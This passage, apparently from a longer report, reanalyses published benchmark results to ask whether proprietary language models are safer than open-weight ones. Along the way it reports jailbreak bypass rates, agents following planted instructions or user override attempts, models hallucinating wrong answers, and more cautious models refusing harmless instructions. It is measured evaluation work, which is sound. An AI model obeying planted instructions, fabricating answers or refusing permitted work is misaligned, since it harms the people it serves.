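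Some of the difference in refusals may also come from filters outside the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the safeguards trained into the model. It tested the US models' refusals with their developers' external filters switched on, as they are for ordinary users.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models. They too tested Claude together with its safeguards, and they work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

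### A small matched comparison of agents

Several pairs of models can be matched on capability using the audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang and colleagues. They didn't calculate a gap between open-weight and proprietary models, so the calculations below are new, using only their published scores.

The audit's main comparison lists ten proprietary and eight open-weight models, counting Mistral Large as open-weight, with scores on both AgentHarm and InjecAgent. An AgentHarm score is higher when the agent completes less of a harmful task. An InjecAgent score is the share of planted instructions that the agent resists. The raw gap in favour of the proprietary models is 0.09 on AgentHarm and 0.26 on InjecAgent.

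The proprietary models are also more capable, averaging 54% on the GPQA science exam against 43% for the open-weight models. Matching each open-weight model with a proprietary one within 2 points on GPQA gives four pairs. A positive difference means that the proprietary model did better:

| Open-weight model (GPQA) | Proprietary model (GPQA) | AgentHarm difference | InjecAgent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
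| Mixtral-8x22B (33.2) | Claude 3 Haiku (33.3) | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Large (44.0) | Nova Lite (42.0) | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (46.7) | Nova Pro (46.9) | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (50.0) | GPT-4.1 nano (50.3) | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.24 |

After matching, the AgentHarm gap is three times as large and the InjecAgent gap is almost unchanged. The averages alone could suggest that capability had masked most of the proprietary advantage on AgentHarm.

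The individual pairs don't support that conclusion. On AgentHarm, two pairs differ by more than 0.5 and the other two hardly differ. On InjecAgent, one pair accounts for two-thirds of the total difference. With only four pairs and such uneven differences, the 95% interval is about −0.23 to 0.78 for AgentHarm and about −0.22 to 0.69 for InjecAgent.

The choice of Llama-3.3-70B as the match for GPT-4.1 nano is also arbitrary. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 49.1 on GPQA, which is also within 2 points of GPT-4.1 nano, and the matching rule doesn't favour either model. Using Qwen-2.5-72B instead lowers the matched gap to 0.22 on AgentHarm and 0.08 on InjecAgent, so the InjecAgent gap looks large or small depending on which model is used.

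Regression uses all 18 models and gives another answer. With GPQA as the measure of capability, the adjusted gap is 0.08 on AgentHarm and 0.22 on InjecAgent:

| Method | Models used | AgentHarm gap | InjecAgent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Matching, with Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Matching, with Qwen-2.5-72B | 8 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Regression | 18 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

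On AgentHarm, matching gives a much larger gap than regression because of which models it leaves out. It drops Llama-3.1-8B, which has the best score of all 18 models (0.89), because no proprietary model has a close enough GPQA score. Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral Large, which tie for the worst score (0.24), are both matched with proprietary models that score above 0.75.

The regression doesn't settle whether the gap remains. Its 95% interval is about −0.16 to 0.32 for AgentHarm and runs from almost exactly zero to 0.44 for InjecAgent. The InjecAgent interval is too narrow, because the regression treats the three Llama models as independent.

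The scores add more uncertainty. The GPQA figures come from the models' providers, who may have run the exam in different ways, so a match within 2 points is less exact than it looks. Many models also gave unusable answers on InjecAgent, which the scores exclude. In the original four pairs, the matched gap is 0.25 if all unusable answers count as successful attacks and 0.16 if they all count as safe.

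The differences within these pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so estimating the average to within 0.1 in either direction would take about 35 independent pairs, many more than this comparison has. Independent pairs are harder to get than additional models. The three Llama models all score between 0.31 and 0.35 on InjecAgent, so adding ten more would mostly add information about Llama. Leaving out those three shrinks the raw gap from 0.26 to 0.11.

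## Is the remaining difference due to openness or to the developer?

Suppose someone collected those 35 independent pairs and found that proprietary models were 10 points safer than equally capable open-weight ones. The 10 points still wouldn't be an effect of openness, because different companies made most of the models in the two groups and put different amounts of work into safety training. Some proprietary models also sit behind filters that check what users send and what the model returns.

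Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so a finished model would get the same score the day before its release and the day after. Openness can therefore affect a benchmark score only through what people do before or after the release. A company that plans to publish the weights may put less work into safety training, because anyone who downloads them can undo it, or more, because the company can't withdraw the model later. After the release, other groups can retrain the model, and a study may test their version.

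An adjusted gap therefore has three possible causes, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training (all training after the base stage, including safety training) | Open-weight and proprietary models with the same post-training, without filters | The gap disappears |
| Filters outside the model | One model with and without a filter | The filter produces a gap of similar size |
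| Openness | Open-weight and proprietary models of equal capability from the same developer, without filters, repeated for several developers | A gap remains, usually in the same direction |

These causes can overlap. If a company gives a model less safety training because it plans to release the weights, openness affects trustworthiness through post-training. Comparing models with identical post-training would hide that effect.

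### OpenAI's open-weight and proprietary models

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and proprietary o4-mini are the closest match within one company. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that o4-mini is slightly better at reasoning and coding. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests and used techniques similar to those for o3, another proprietary model.

| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
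|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers in realistic conversations (average of 11 categories) | 88% | 83% |
| Resisting known jailbreaks (average of 4 categories) | 99% | 98% |
| Keeping the operator's instructions secret | 83% | 99% |
| Obeying the operator when a user tries to override its instructions | 78% | 92% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 87% | 82% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | 90% | 95% |

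On harmful requests, the open-weight model scored higher than o4-mini in nine of the 11 categories and tied in one. On BBQ, it was better at avoiding guesses based on stereotypes but worse on the version that mostly tests reading comprehension.

gpt-oss-120b was clearly weakest at putting the instructions of the operator (the company that builds a product on the model) above the user's. OpenAI doesn't know why. Size doesn't obviously explain this, because the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored lower than gpt-oss-120b on obeying the operator (64%) but higher on keeping the operator's instructions secret (88%).

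The model card also reports that gpt-oss-120b hallucinates more than o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time and o4-mini 36%. OpenAI attributes this to smaller models knowing less. That can't fully explain the gap, because on the questions each model failed to answer correctly, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer instead of no answer 70% of the time and o4-mini 56%. But on SimpleQA, a broader set of factual questions, this rate was higher for o4-mini (98%) than for gpt-oss-120b (94%), so the two models don't differ consistently in how readily they guess.

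This comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. Still, it shows that an open-weight model can refuse at least as often as a proprietary model of similar ability. OpenAI warns that some businesses will need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products, so gpt-oss users may get less protection.

Results for agents are harder to interpret. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Attackers achieved their goals less often with gpt-oss-120b than with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but gpt-oss-120b completed only 36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2 and 85% for GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss-120b complied with most attacks but often failed to complete them, so the lower attack success rate isn't evidence of better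 safety training.

On ordinary tasks, gpt-oss-120b came within 10 points of GPT-5.4 in two of the 14 areas tested, telecoms and Windows computers. In telecoms, attacks by both users and third parties succeeded more often against gpt-oss-120b. On Windows, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 against third parties but better against malicious users. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of openness because these results are mixed and GPT-5.4 is also the newer model.

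### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google also makes both kinds of model. In the hospital-robot study, Nakao and Takemoto found an average violation rate of 64.4% for its open-weight Gemma models and 28.0% for its proprietary Gemini models. The difference is 36 percentage points, compared with 41 between all the open-weight and all the proprietary models in the study.

The gap between Google's open-weight Gemma and its proprietary Gemini is only slightly smaller than the overall gap. It should be much smaller if the overall gap came mainly from some companies caring more about safety than others. Something that differs between Gemma and Gemini probably matters more, and size is an obvious candidate.

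Comparing Gemma with Gemini holds the developer constant, but the models probably differ greatly in size. The largest Gemma models have about 30 billion parameters. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro has 3 trillion, about 100 times as many, with a 90% interval from 0.9 to 9.6 trillion. The paper estimates the sizes of proprietary models from how many questions about obscure facts they answer correctly, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Across 93 open-weight models of known size, factual accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

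By the earlier rough calculation, size and release date could explain all of the overall gap in the hospital-robot study if the proprietary models had about 400 billion parameters each. Li estimates that GPT-5.4 has about 1.1 trillion and Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.9 trillion, although either figure could be wrong by a factor of three. If violation rates keep falling with size at the same pace, size could explain even more of the gap than that calculation suggested. The earlier cautions still apply, and the regression left out DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest open-weight model in the study, because it was the only one from its family.

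### How much do developers differ?

Nakao and Takemoto's averages for each family show large differences between developers:

| Family | Type | Average violation rate | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Proprietary | 13.5% | 5.9 points |
| Gemini | Proprietary | 28.0% | 8.0 points |
| GPT | Proprietary | 36.9% | 21.1 points |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 63.4% | 18.9 points |
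| Gemma | Open-weight | 64.4% | 25.3 points |
| Llama | Open-weight | 80.7% | 11.1 points |

Claude and GPT are both proprietary, but they are 23 points apart, which is more than half the overall gap. Part of that difference comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an outlier. Without it, the GPT average would be about 32%.

All three proprietary families still did better than all three open-weight ones. If openness made no difference and the families ranked in random order, this would happen one time in 20. The evidence is weaker than that, because the open-weight families also include many small models.

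Llama and Qwen are 17 points apart, yet Nakao and Takemoto estimated almost no difference between open-weight families after adjusting for size and release date. Release date could explain the gap, because the general-purpose Llama models in the study all date from 2024, while Qwen and Gemma include models from 2025 and 2026. The regression estimates a difference of 13 points per standard deviation of release date, so Llama would need to be only about 1.3 standard deviations older than Qwen to account for all 17 points.

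If all of a company's models are from one year, the data can't distinguish the effect of the company's safety practices from the state of the field that year. Safety training in 2024 may have been worse across the field, or only at Meta.

Four families are also too few to measure how much families differ. Suppose each had 11 models, and the true family averages, after adjusting for size and date, had a standard deviation of 5 points. Models within a family still differ by about 15 points after the adjustment. With that much noise, a study would estimate no family effect just over a quarter of the time. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, this would happen about 8% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against very large family differences but is consistent with moderate ones, and Nakao and Takemoto call it suggestive. It also covers only open-weight families, so it can't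 explain why Claude did better than GPT.

Some of the variation among a developer's own models seems to reflect how cautious each version is. Among both Claude and Gemini models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, with rank correlations of −0.89 for the seven Claude models and −0.82 for the seven Gemini models. A developer can therefore lower a model's violation rate partly by making it refuse more, but this also makes the model less useful.

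### A habit that can change within one generation

Hallucination gives stronger evidence that a developer's choices matter, because models from the same developer can behave in opposite ways. Li asked 201 models about obscure facts and measured how often, when they didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. AA-Omniscience uses a similar measure.

| Models | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
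|---|---|
| Claude (average) | 11% |
| Smaller Gemma models | 89% to 97% |
| Larger Gemma models and Gemini | 10% to 90% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98% to 99% |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 3% to 4% |

Li's description of this share as a stable signature of the vendor seems to overstate its stability. Google's larger models cover most of the possible range, and OpenAI's went from almost always guessing to almost never guessing within one generation. On one set of hard questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the time, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% of the time.

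None of these changes involved openness, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models are all proprietary. Greater knowledge is also unlikely to explain OpenAI's change, because the newer models are small. Different post-training is the most plausible explanation.

Any hallucination gap between open-weight and proprietary models therefore depends on which generation of models a study includes. The smaller Gemma models would look slightly better than GPT-4.1 at abstaining when they lack the answer, but about 90 points worse than GPT-5 mini.

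### Filters and other software around the model

An external filter could produce a large gap by itself. Open-weight models in the hospital-robot study had an average violation rate of about 69%. A filter that blocked two-thirds of those violations would reduce the rate to about 23%, below the proprietary average of 28%, without any change to the models.

Nakao and Takemoto reached the proprietary models through their developers' interfaces and ran the open-weight models on their own computers, so any filters would have helped only the proprietary group. But filters probably weren't the main cause of the difference, because one designed to catch weapons instructions or abuse may not flag an order to change the settings on a medical device.

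The cleanest test would be to run one open-weight model with and without a filter on the same harmful and harmless requests. This would show how much a filter can do, though companies' own filters may work better or worse.

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it uses them. When the attacker was the user, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 38.6% in OpenClaw. Success rates on ordinary tasks were nearly the same, at 80.5% and 78.5% respectively.

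The change of framework may not account for all 20 points. The researchers had developed the attacks against agents such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, so some attacks may have been less suited to OpenClaw.

Chen and colleagues report that agents built on open-weight models are easier to misuse, but comparing frameworks weakens that conclusion. It rests largely on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on which 59.6% of these attacks succeeded in OpenClaw. That is 21 percentage points more than for GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, but almost the same as for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework. The gap between the two models could therefore appear or vanish depending on which framework each one runs in. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the only open-weight model they ran in OpenClaw, so the result could reflect DeepSeek's training rather than the model's openness.

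Filters can't fully explain the differences between developers either. Dziemian and colleagues reported on a competition whose organisers had asked companies to switch off extra filters, and Claude Opus 4.5 still resisted planted instructions far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Do alignment and guardrails explain the proprietary lead?

*MLA-Trust* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as agents that operate websites and phone apps, and the five proprietary models took the top five places. It concludes that their lead comes from safety training and guardrails, not just from size or architecture. The 2024 version of *MultiTrust* (Zhang and colleagues), which shares several researchers with *MLA-Trust*, gives much the same explanation for the lead of GPT-4V and Claude 3.

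The explanation is plausible, but MLA-Trust can't establish it because the study didn't match models on size or capability, and didn't test any model both with and without its guardrails. Yang and colleagues also report that larger models tended to be more trustworthy, so size could be another explanation. The best open-weight model, LLaVA-OneVision, fits this trend with 72 billion parameters, but Pixtral-12B, one of their examples of a larger model doing well, came 11th out of 13.

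Their published scores do allow one rough match. LLaVA-OneVision and the proprietary Gemini 2.0 Flash were about equally good at seven ordinary tasks, such as shopping and looking up information, with average accuracies of 38% and 37%. On five tests that asked for harmful content or actions, the results were:

| Comparison | Open-weight refusal rate | Proprietary refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
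| All 8 open-weight and all 5 proprietary models | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 54% | 13 points |

About two-thirds of the gap remains in this pair. That fits the view that ability isn't the only cause, but this is only one pair, and the comparison can't separate the effects of Google's post-training from those of any filters on its service.

In the same study, GPT-4o refused 90.5% of harmful requests in an ordinary chat but only 70.2% of similar ones when it worked as an agent. This 20-point drop is as large as the gap between the two groups, so a chat filter or a chat-based safety score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has tools.

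### What other people do with released weights

Openness has its most direct effect after release, when groups other than the original developer can retrain the model. The hospital-robot study by Nakao and Takemoto shows that this can help or harm. Among the medical models retrained from Llama, the UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than the originals, while the Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM models had higher ones. The original weights were open in every case, so the differences must come from the later training.

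OpenAI can change or withdraw a proprietary model if it finds a fault, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss. However, a business that finds a new jailbreak can retrain its own copy of gpt-oss to resist it. Tests of the original weights don't measure either of these effects of openness. To estimate them, researchers would need to test the versions people use and weight the results by usage.
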